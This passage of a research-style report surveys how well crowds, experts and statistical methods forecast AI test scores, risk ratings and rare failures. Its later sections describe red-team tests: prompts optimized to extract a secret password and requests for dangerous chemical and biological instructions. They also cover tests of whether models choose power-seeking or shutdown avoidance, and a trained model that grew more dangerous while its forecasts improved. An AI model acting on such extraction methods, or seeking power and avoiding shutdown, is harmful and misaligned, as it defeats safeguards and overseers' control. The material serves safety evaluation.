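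Epoch AI's analysis of the 2025 AI Digest survey offers a small hint that forecasting skill lasts. In the survey, 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, predicted a year of AI progress. Two participants already known for their forecasting came 3rd and 14th. But Epoch AI named them after the results were in and didn't report how other experienced forecasters did. A fair test would list the known forecasters beforehand and compare all of them with the rest.

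None of these studies tracked the same people across questions about how particular models would behave, such as how often each new version of a chatbot makes up facts. Most of their AI questions were about how far the whole field would advance, which people can partly predict by extending industry trends. Forecasting how one unreleased model will behave depends more on knowing how its developer trained it. An employee who worked on the model may know far more about its training than a superforecaster does, but may also have a reason to predict good behavior.

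A developer can start measuring whether forecasting skill lasts and transfers by recording the same people's forecasts for each release. Until it has enough results, their records on other subjects would be only a modest guide. Suppose skill at forecasting world events carries over to model behavior about as well as political experts' skill carried over to other fields, with a correlation of 0.35. We would then expect someone two standard deviations above average on world events to be only 0.7 standard deviations above average on model behavior, better than about three-quarters of forecasters.

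## How crowds have done at forecasting AI test results

Crowds have been forecasting AI test scores for several years, mostly by predicting the best score any AI system would reach by a given date. Their forecasts have often been too low.

### Early tournaments

In August 2021, forecasters hired through the prediction company Hypermind began estimating the highest scores AI systems would reach on two tests. MATH contains problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exams in subjects from high school to professional level. The forecasters expected the record on MATH to be 12.7 percent in June 2022, but it was 50.3 percent. A single language model, Minerva, had raised the record from about 7 percent. Progress on MMLU was also much faster than they had thought likely.

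In July 2022, the Metaculus crowd gave sensible ranges for the June 2023 records, which turned out to be 69.6 percent on MATH and 86.4 percent on MMLU. Hypermind's forecasters had another month to gather information, but the MMLU result fell far outside their range. Two questions are too few to rank the sites. The Metaculus crowd also had an easier task than the 2021 forecasters because it made its forecasts after MATH scores had jumped.

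Forecasters who miss such a jump can start from an outdated record. In the first round of the 2022 tournament on existential risk, superforecasters gave a 5 percent chance that the MATH record would exceed 55 percent in 2024, because they had overlooked Minerva, which had already reached 50 percent. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament, but not by enough. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave the eventual outcome a probability of 9.3 percent on MATH and 7.2 percent on MMLU, while AI experts gave 21.4 and 25 percent.

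Metaculus had a weaker record on a larger set of questions. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analyzed 69 resolved questions from a set that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. The average logarithmic score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on the site. Higher scores are better, and a forecast that treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely scores 0. Most questions had between 25 and 100 forecasters, and the number made no visible difference to accuracy.

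The crowd underestimated test scores but overestimated computing power and the number of new research papers, so its forecasts had no overall bias across the 69 questions. Correcting every forecast for pessimism about AI would therefore have improved some and made others worse. Most of these questions closed before or soon after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, and forecasters may have learned from the surprises since then.

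### The AI Digest survey

As a group, the 421 people who took the AI Digest survey about progress in 2025 followed AI closely and expected a lot from it. Most of them came through AI Digest's posts on X and its newsletter, Epoch AI reports. Almost three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

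The survey covered five benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. Near the start of the survey, OpenAI announced o3, a model that greatly raised the records on two of the benchmarks. The table lists the records after that announcement, the median forecasts and the results.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Record after o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
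| SWE-Bench Verified | Real problems in Python software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 is the performance of the code the AI starts with, and 1 is a level set by human experts. The other four scores are percentages, so we can average their errors and compare the average with that of a forecaster who assumed the records would not change.

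| Benchmark | Crowd's error, in points | Error of "no change", in points |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 88 − 80.9 = 7.1 | 80.9 − 71.7 = 9.2 |
| Cybench | 82 − 62 = 20.0 | 82 − 35 = 47.0 |
| OSWorld | 72.6 − 60 = 12.6 | 72.6 − 24.5 = 48.1 |
| FrontierMath | 40.7 − 40 = 0.7 | 40.7 − 24 = 16.7 |
| Average | 40.4 / 4 = 10.1 | 121.0 / 4 = 30.3 |

The crowd's average error was a third as large as that of predicting "no change," but that rule is easy to beat because a record can only rise. Predicting that AI would close half the gap between each record and 100 percent would have given an average error of 12.8 points, not much worse than the crowd's. The choice of half benefits from hindsight, since another fraction would have done worse, but a simple guess about the pace of progress can still achieve most of the crowd's improvement over "no change."

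The almost perfect forecast on FrontierMath was partly luck. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 people on the survey's leaderboard made their forecasts before o3 was announced and 275 made them after. The median FrontierMath forecast was around 30 percent too low in the earlier group and around 10 percent too high in the later group. Combining the groups cancelled much of the error, but a survey that opened a month later would have been less accurate.

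Forecasters who answered later did better overall, probably because they knew about the latest model. The leaderboard positions that the AI Futures Project gives for its staff imply that 33 of the top 40 forecasters answered after o3, though people who did so made up only two-thirds of all forecasters.

The forecasters' reasoning helps explain why their forecasts were too low on Cybench and too high on SWE-Bench Verified. On Cybench, many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, since these might suggest their models were useful to criminals. Some also judged the test hard without looking at how quickly scores had been rising. On SWE-Bench Verified, the only test where the crowd's forecast was clearly too high, forecasters expected companies to train heavily for a test they often cite in their announcements, and expected scores to climb quickly to about 90 percent, as they had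 on other tests. In both cases, forecasters had to predict what companies would choose to do as well as what their models could do.

Changes in the tests also affected the results. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the final record was for a slightly different test from the one people had forecast. Epoch AI first listed that record as 66.3 percent and later corrected it to 72.6, and the correction alone raised the crowd's average error from 8.5 points to 10.1. On FrontierMath, the starting score of 24 percent came from OpenAI's own testing. Epoch AI, whose tests decided the final result, never measured o3 above 18.7 percent.

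Participants could also give a range they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing each result. The share of ranges that contained the result was between 70 percent (on Cybench) and 87 percent (on SWE-Bench Verified), and averaged 81 percent over the five tests. That is close to 80, but only 127 to 149 people gave valid ranges for each test. Everyone was also forecasting the same five results, so a single surprise could have made most of the ranges wrong.

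The same people were less accurate about the effects of AI outside tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach combined annualized revenue of $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, and only 58 percent of their forecast ranges contained it. They also expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

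People who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to predict higher scores. Their forecasts for the five tests were slightly less accurate than the others', but the difference could easily be due to chance. A company choosing forecasters could therefore accept people with a range of views about the long-term future of AI.

### OpenAI's risk levels

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its assessment of the dangers of its models. OpenAI's safety rules at the time rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas. The median forecaster gave a 60 percent chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise from low to medium, and a 65 percent chance of the same for a model's ability to act autonomously. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the median was a 30 percent chance of a rise from medium to high. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score,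 on the 0-to-1 scale, is

(0.40² + 0.70² + 0.35²) / 3 = (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.1225) / 3 = 0.2575

Always saying 50 percent would have scored 0.25, so the crowd did slightly worse than someone who knew nothing about the subject.

Three questions are too few to prove much. If the median on weapons had been 32 percent instead of 30, the crowd would have beaten the 50 percent rule. Perfectly calibrated forecasts would also produce this result fairly often. If the events were independent and had exactly the stated probabilities, all three would happen 12 percent of the time (0.60 × 0.30 × 0.65). They were probably not independent, since one unusually capable model could raise several ratings, which would make the result even less surprising.

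The reasons for the error in the weapons forecast are fairly clear. A model could meet OpenAI's definition of "high" either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training. Many forecasters argued that the first was unlikely, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But the rating rose because of the second, which they had paid too little attention to.

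A fourth question, whether the rating for persuasion would rise, was never answered because OpenAI dropped that category from its rules in April 2025. The median forecaster had given a 40 percent chance of a rise. A developer that asks people to forecast its own risk ratings should therefore settle the definitions and the tests behind them in advance.

### Help with biology

Forecasters have underestimated AI's scores on biology tests and overestimated its practical help. In the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters predicted when AI would reach various abilities. Most expected it to take until after 2030 for AI to match the best of five teams of virologists on a test about fixing problems in laboratory experiments.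 OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The timing matters because the forecasters thought this ability would make a deadly epidemic more likely. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, but at 1.5 percent if AI could match the virologists. A government that relied on the forecast date would have expected several years to prepare for a fivefold increase in risk. The estimated increase is much harder to check than the date, because nobody can observe a probability directly.

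Forecasters in a later study made the opposite error. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a randomized trial by the nonprofit Active Site. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use language models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. The table shows the predicted and actual percentages of novices who completed all three main tasks.

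| Median forecast from | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages imply that 5 of 76 people succeeded without language models and 4 of 77 with them. A group of 77 could have only four successes even if the true rate were about 13 percent, so the trial does not rule out that the models gave useful help. Still, the overall forecast of 27 percent looks much too high. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, perhaps because people who do such work every day forget how hard it is for beginners, but there were only 17 virologists.

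The two studies are consistent, because a model can answer written questions about a failed experiment better than a virologist and still be unable to guide a novice through the lab work. A crowd's record of forecasting test scores is therefore weak evidence of how well it would predict what people can do with a model after release. The forecasters in the trial seem to have assumed that test scores were more closely tied to what people can do with the model than they were.

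### Panels and forecasts for 2026

Recent panels have again underestimated test scores. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from late 2025, in which the median expert predicted that the record AI score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

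That error is less dramatic than it sounds, because the set contained only 15 problems. A reader of the report pointed out that four earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem is worth almost 7 percentage points, so the experts' forecast for 2026 amounted to about two solved problems. With so few problems, a couple of lucky answers can look like years of progress. The experts' forecast was still too low, but a larger test would give a better estimate of how much.

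In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the length of the longest software task that AI could complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. METR, an evaluation organization, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert, and the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3 hours for the public, 3.4 for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and within 10 percent of the experts'.

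Individual forecasters with good records have had similar trouble. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, made ten predictions in January 2026 about tasks such as playing a video game or solving the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In August, Cotra judged in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that AI was reaching such milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than predicted. AI was well ahead of schedule in mathematics but roughly on schedule in planning events and making videos. The sample probably exaggerates how fast AI is improving at work in general, because Cotra chose tasks that were easy to specify and notes that these also tend to be easier for AI.

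But some forecasts have overestimated progress. The scenario *AI 2027*, written by a small group who expected extremely fast progress, included numerical predictions for 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on them was roughly 65 percent as fast as predicted. A developer who raises every forecast to correct for past underestimates may therefore make some of them worse, because the right correction depends on who made the forecast. The AI Digest crowd's forecasts were about 7 points too low on average across the four tests scored as percentages, but adding 7 points to each would have doubled the error in its forecast for SWE-Bench Verified.

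AI Digest and the AI Futures Project opened a new survey in January 2026. Its questions cover the whole year, so it cannot yet show whether the crowd has improved.

### The best model or a particular one

Almost all of these forecasts were about the best score any model would reach. A developer preparing a release needs a forecast for one particular model, which is usually harder.

Suppose five companies each release a model, and each model's score on a test has an expected value of 70 percent and a standard deviation of 8 points, independently of the others. The best of the five scores will be about 79 on average, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. A crowd that correctly predicted 79 for the best score would be 9 points too high, on average, for any one of the models. Even the right forecast for one model, 70, would have a larger typical error than the forecast for the best score,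 because when one company's model scores poorly, another's may score well.

A record score also never gets worse, but a new model can do worse than the one before it, as OpenAI's rates of hateful content show. Someone who learned to forecast from records might expect steady improvement and be unprepared for a decline.

People forecasting record scores also do not know which models anyone will test. The final RE-Bench score in the AI Digest survey came from Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher, but neither had a result. A developer can avoid this problem by deciding in advance to run a given test on its candidate model.

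*A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) is a game that comes closer to what a developer needs. Players see one question at a time and give the probability that GPT-4, as it was at launch, answered it correctly. The first question is to name the capital of France. Later ones involve topics such as chess, the word game Wordle and integration by parts. After the last question, players see their logarithmic penalty and the average penalty of other players on each question.

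Most players did badly by this measure. The average penalties that Carlini lists for the 28 questions have a mean of 1.40, which is the penalty for giving the correct outcome a probability of about 25 percent. Always answering 50 percent would give a penalty of 0.69. The average player did better than that on only two questions, the ones about the capital of France and integration by parts.

However, these are averages of individual penalties, and the penalty of a combined crowd forecast could be far lower. Suppose GPT-4 answers a question correctly after four of five players gave this a probability of 99.9 percent and the fifth gave it 0.1 percent. The fifth player's penalty is 6.9 and the others' are almost zero, so the average is 1.38, a poor score and about what Carlini's players received. The mean of their probabilities is 80 percent, which has a penalty of only 0.22, a good score. Under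 the logarithmic score, the penalty of the mean probability is never higher than the players' average penalty.

The results therefore show that many players were too confident, but they do not show whether a crowd of players could predict GPT-4. Testing that would require averaging the players' probabilities for each question and scoring the average. Carlini also appears to have looked for questions that reveal surprising strengths and weaknesses, which would make them harder to predict than a random sample of what people ask a chatbot. A player who misjudges individual questions may also still be able to predict a total score, because errors on different questions partly cancel.

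Carlini's game is three years old, and its players could have tried GPT-4 before playing. People forecasting a candidate model usually can't try it first, unless they work for the developer or one of its outside testers. But a developer's staff would have the results of earlier tests, while Carlini's players mostly relied on their general impression of the model.

### Crowds against projections

A crowd is worth using only if it forecasts better than a simple calculation. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, compared the two on 16 questions from its forecasting site, Foretell. The questions covered technology policy trends, such as trade between the United States and China, visas for Chinese nationals and military spending on AI, but none covered AI test scores. For each trend, a standard statistical method projected the past figures forward with a 95 percent confidence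 interval.

Since the trends had different units, CSET divided each error by the width of that interval. For example, the projection for US-China trade in 2020 was $635 billion, with an interval $151 billion wide. The crowd predicted $510 billion, and the true figure was $560 billion. The projection was too high by 0.50 interval widths (75/151), and the crowd's forecast was too low by 0.33 (50/151). The crowd correctly expected trade to fall short of the trend but overestimated the shortfall.

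Across the 16 questions, the crowd's average error was 0.34 and the projection's was about 0.55. The crowd was more accurate on eight questions and the projection on three. On the other five, their errors differed by less than 0.1, which CSET counted as a tie. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as eight to three would occur about 23 percent of the time, so the count of wins is weak evidence that the crowd is better. The gap in average error is more impressive, but a few large misses by the projection could account for much of it.

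The crowd may also have had an unfair advantage. Some questions stayed open during the period being forecast, so people could have used early figures. CSET repeated the comparison using earlier forecasts on the questions where this seemed most likely to matter and found no important difference. At least some of the forecasts also covered 2020, when the pandemic disrupted trade and office work. This favored the crowd, because people knew about the pandemic and projections from past figures did not include it.

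Some of the crowd's worst errors came from following the news too closely or not closely enough. It expected US military spending on AI to rise well above its trend, but spending fell below it. It also expected investment in facial recognition and media controversy about it to continue as before, but both dropped sharply.

CSET thinks the results support combining projections with human judgment. It says the crowd did not seem to defer to the projections too much or too little, which suggests that people could see them. If so, the crowd was using the second kind of hybrid, in which people adjust a statistical forecast, and their adjustments usually helped.

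The results of the 2022 existential risk tournament were less favorable, since even the median forecast did not clearly beat extending the trend. This may be partly because the tournament asked about events several years away, for which forecasters had less recent news to use. Many of its questions were also about slow changes or rare events that did not happen, and simple rules predict both well. Human judgment should have more room to help with AI test scores, which change quickly, but the tournament's forecasters were too cautious on those questions.

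## Statistical forecasts from test results

A statistical model can turn test results into a forecast without anyone judging each case. The simplest kind extends a trend in past scores, and crowds have not always beaten it. Other methods estimate the likelihood of failures too rare to appear in a small test, or ask a language model to predict an experiment's result.

### Extending a trend in scores

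METR's time horizon is probably the best-known trend in AI. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI model then attempts the same tasks. Its chance of success falls as the tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to this decline. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. Success can vary a lot between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

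Horizons have grown exponentially. If the longest horizon is H today and doubles every T months, then after t months it will be

H × 2^(t/T)

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the doubling time T was about seven months. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated it at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Horizons grow by a factor of 3.3 a year at the older rate and 10 at the newer one.

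A small error in the doubling time grows quickly. If the 3.6-month estimate is off by 10 percent in either direction, a year's growth could be from 8.2 to 13 times. Starting from the 27 hours that METR reported in November for the best public model, the forecast for a year later would range from about 220 to 350 hours. After two years, the growth would be between 67 and 170 times.

The starting year can matter even more. In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated the trend with a larger set of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon at the time, about five hours. The table extends three versions of the trend one year from that point.

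| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Forecast from 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 18 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 35 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 86 hours |

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast that had this problem. In mid-January, the long-run trend implied a time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and Cotra chose a median of 24 in case growth had sped up. A few weeks later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra raised the guess to over 100. The first forecast looks better so far, since the November figure was 27 hours, but METR measured that figure on new, harder tasks, so it is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. The change of tasks is probably also why growth from 5 to 27 hours in a year implies a doubling time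 of almost five months rather than 3.6.

The data is weakest for long tasks. In January METR had 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR changed its tasks and testing software, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and its estimate for an early GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes.

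The rate of growth seems easier to measure than the horizons themselves. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the November rate, an error of that size equals more than four months of progress.

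An exponential trend also assumes that every doubling of the time horizon is equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the easier range between 2023, when GPT-4's horizon was under four minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour. This may explain part of the apparent speed-up since 2023.

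Some of the speed-up was probably real. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability began to rise faster around 2024, when companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Forecasts from a trend fitted just before then would have been too low. The measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

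Most benchmarks have a maximum score, which an exponential trend would eventually exceed. One remedy is to extend the trend in the log-odds of the score instead. Suppose the record on a test rises from 20 to 50 percent in a year. Extending either the score or its log-odds in a straight line gives 80 percent a year later. After another year, the score's line gives an impossible 110 percent, while the log-odds line gives 94 percent. This method works only if the forecaster knows the maximum. METR does not fit a curve with a ceiling to time horizons because nothing in the data shows growth slowing down, and small differences in the data would produce very different ceilings.

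A developer can also train several small models, plot their error rates against the computing power used to train each, and extend the trend line to the planned model. Suppose the error rate falls by a tenth with every doubling of computing power. If a small model gets 40 percent of questions wrong, a model trained with about a thousand times as much computing power (ten doublings) should get about 14 percent wrong (40 × 0.9¹⁰). The developer gets this forecast before paying for the full training run, but the forecast depends on the large model's training resembling that of the small ones.

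Finally, forecasters can predict one test result from others. Some convert Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on a single scale, into a METR time horizon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared these converted horizons with those that OpenAI and Google report for real work inside the companies. At 80 percent reliability, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These are one commentator's estimates, and we can't tell from them how much of the gap comes from a poor conversion. Some gap is expected, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most jobs. Test results may be a poor guide to practical use, as in the laboratory trial with novices.

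### Estimating failures too rare to see

Trends in scores are no help with a failure that has never appeared in a test. Jones and colleagues get around this by measuring how close each prompt comes to causing one. If a model gives a harmful reply to some prompt once in 1,000 tries, a tester who collects a single reply will almost certainly record a pass. Collecting many replies would reveal the small probability. Jones and colleagues use the highest of these probabilities to forecast what will happen with far more prompts. Their method has five steps:

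1. Collect m test prompts of the kind that people will type after release. For each one, estimate p, the probability that the model's reply shows the behavior. A tester can sample many replies or, for a specific wording, calculate the probability directly from the model.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A higher probability gives a higher score.
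3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. Treat the highest as a score that about 1 in m prompts would reach, the next as one that 2 in m would reach, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
5. Extend the line to n prompts by setting S to 1/n. The forecast for the highest score is ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) turns it back into a probability.

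The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the largest values follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume their scores follow the Gumbel pattern, which gives a straight line on this scale.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts on a chatbot that occasionally adds an unrequested recipe to its replies. The highest probability of a recipe is 1 percent, the tenth highest is 0.1 percent, and the eight in between fall on the same line. Then a is about −5.68, b is about −15.6, and every tenfold increase in prompts raises the highest score by 0.41.

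| Number of prompts | Highest score | Highest probability of a recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | −1.53 | 1% |
| 10,000 | −1.12 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.72 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | −0.31 | 26% |

If all the other prompts follow the same line, a developer who collected one reply to each of the 1,000 test prompts would have about a 5 percent chance of seeing a recipe. From 100,000 prompts after release, we would expect about seven recipes.

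For their main test, Jones and colleagues used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had an AI write 100,000 prompts for each substance, used 100 to 1,000 of them to make forecasts, and checked the forecasts against much larger sets. For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

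| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Many of the probabilities were so small that an error of this size hardly mattered, and the average difference between forecast and result was less than 2 percentage points. The forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the result 72 percent of the time.

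Those results mostly concern the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts and searched them for a telltale word. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 17 percentage points. In 75 percent of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any prompt would produce the word in more than half of its replies.

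Jones and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as to act as a medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions like gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error rose to 14 points when no instructions in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when a forecast is most needed. The bell curve's error in those cases was 18 points, so the advantage over it was modest.

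### Why the forecast runs too high or too low

The line through the top ten underestimated the highest probability only 34 percent of the time, so it usually overestimated the risk. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), explains this bias and identifies an important exception. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), apparently a later version of the same work, gives a fuller analysis.

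The overestimate comes from the third step. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as one that about 1 prompt in 1,000 would reach. In a random sample, the highest score is rarer than assumed about 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the tenth highest. The method therefore overestimates how fast scores rise with the number of prompts, which makes the forecast too high. This bias is not a dependable safety margin, even though it errs on the side of caution, because its size varies with the model and the amount of extrapolation.

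The forecast can be much too low when the test misses a rare kind of prompt that often causes failures. Suppose one prompt in 20,000 mentions a particular festival, and the chatbot adds a recipe to 90 percent of its replies to those prompts. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 95 percent chance of including none of them. If it includes none, the forecast for the highest probability of adding a recipe among 100,000 prompts would be 13 percent, when the true figure is 90 percent. The forecast can also be too low if the scores curve upward away from the line, or too high if they flatten out.

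Real prompts seem to cause this kind of underestimate. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven language models they tested. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the worst case among another 2,050 prompts. The second set was only about eight times as large, so the method can fail badly without much extrapolation.

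### Training a model to fail predictably

A better formula won't help if a model's behavior on common prompts is only weakly related to its behavior on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead. During training, a program repeatedly splits a large set of prompts into a small test set and a larger set that stands in for deployment. It uses the small set to forecast the highest scores in the larger set, then adjusts the model to reduce the forecast's error.

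A model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one run without a safeguard against this, the squared forecast error fell by almost 90 percent, but the highest probability of a failure rose from 11 percent to over 50 percent. The standard version therefore makes an adjustment for a prompt only if the adjustment would lower that prompt's risk.

The main experiment used a game in which a small language model had to keep a password secret. Every prompt was an attempt to extract the password, but about 0.3 percent had endings that a program had optimized to defeat this model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, which makes the typical error about eight times smaller. Training the model simply to keep the secret cut the squared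 error by a factor of less than 6, though it lowered the risk about as much.

The gains on real prompts were smaller. A version of the training designed to change the model as little as possible cut the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets. Earlier attempts with the standard version had ruined the model's replies.

None of the trained models had more than 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading chatbots probably have. The training also requires risk scores for a deployment-sized set of prompts, which developers lack when they need a forecast from a small test, so the training would be most useful to a developer that can collect one large set and then must make many forecasts from small ones. A model might also learn to score well without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and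 Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies and found that the original model leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none.

### Language models that predict experiments

Developers also want to know what a change to a model's training will do before they run it, and they may have no series of past results to extend. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can predict such results. The researchers took eight past machine learning contests, such as identifying dog breeds from photographs, and started from a program with a middling score. Three language models proposed changes, such as adding a second model to the program and averaging the two models' predictions, and carried them out. Half of the requests asked for an improvement and half for a change that would worsen the score.

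This produced 269 usable ideas. Five language models then predicted the new score from the task, the code and the proposed change. The researchers plotted the predicted score changes against the actual ones and fitted a line for each model. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in the predicted changes that the actual changes explain, and the slope is how much the predicted change rises for each one-unit rise in the actual change.

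| Model | R² | Slope | Right direction | R² divided by slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% | 0.62 |

Every slope is below 1, so every model underestimated large changes. When an idea changed the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted a change of about 1.2 on average. Scaling the predictions up to correct for this would be a mistake, because the largest changes are partly surprises, and a sensible forecaster with incomplete information will predict smaller changes than the largest ones that occur.

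The last column shows R² divided by the slope, which is the average actual change per unit of predicted change. When Opus 5.5 predicts a change of one standard deviation, the actual change averages about 0.8 standard deviations. By this measure, all five models' predictions are too large, and a developer using them should shrink them.

The predictions are already good enough to help choose which experiments to run. Using a simple statistical model, Bansal and colleagues estimate that the idea Opus 5.5 ranks highest would achieve about 70 percent of the best idea's gain. But accuracy varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on classifying toxic comments and 0.39 on dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.81 to 0.02. A developer would not know in advance how accurate the predictions would be on a new task.

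The three strongest models did worse when they saw a written description of the idea without the code, although most of the differences were within the margin of error. Bansal and colleagues also cite a study by Wang and colleagues in which records of past experiments improved language models' predictions about changes to language-model research code. A developer that has kept such records might therefore get better forecasts than Bansal and colleagues did. None of the 269 ideas concerned how often a chatbot misbehaves, and results from small contests may not carry over to that question.

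### A formula for when a chatbot's output turns bad

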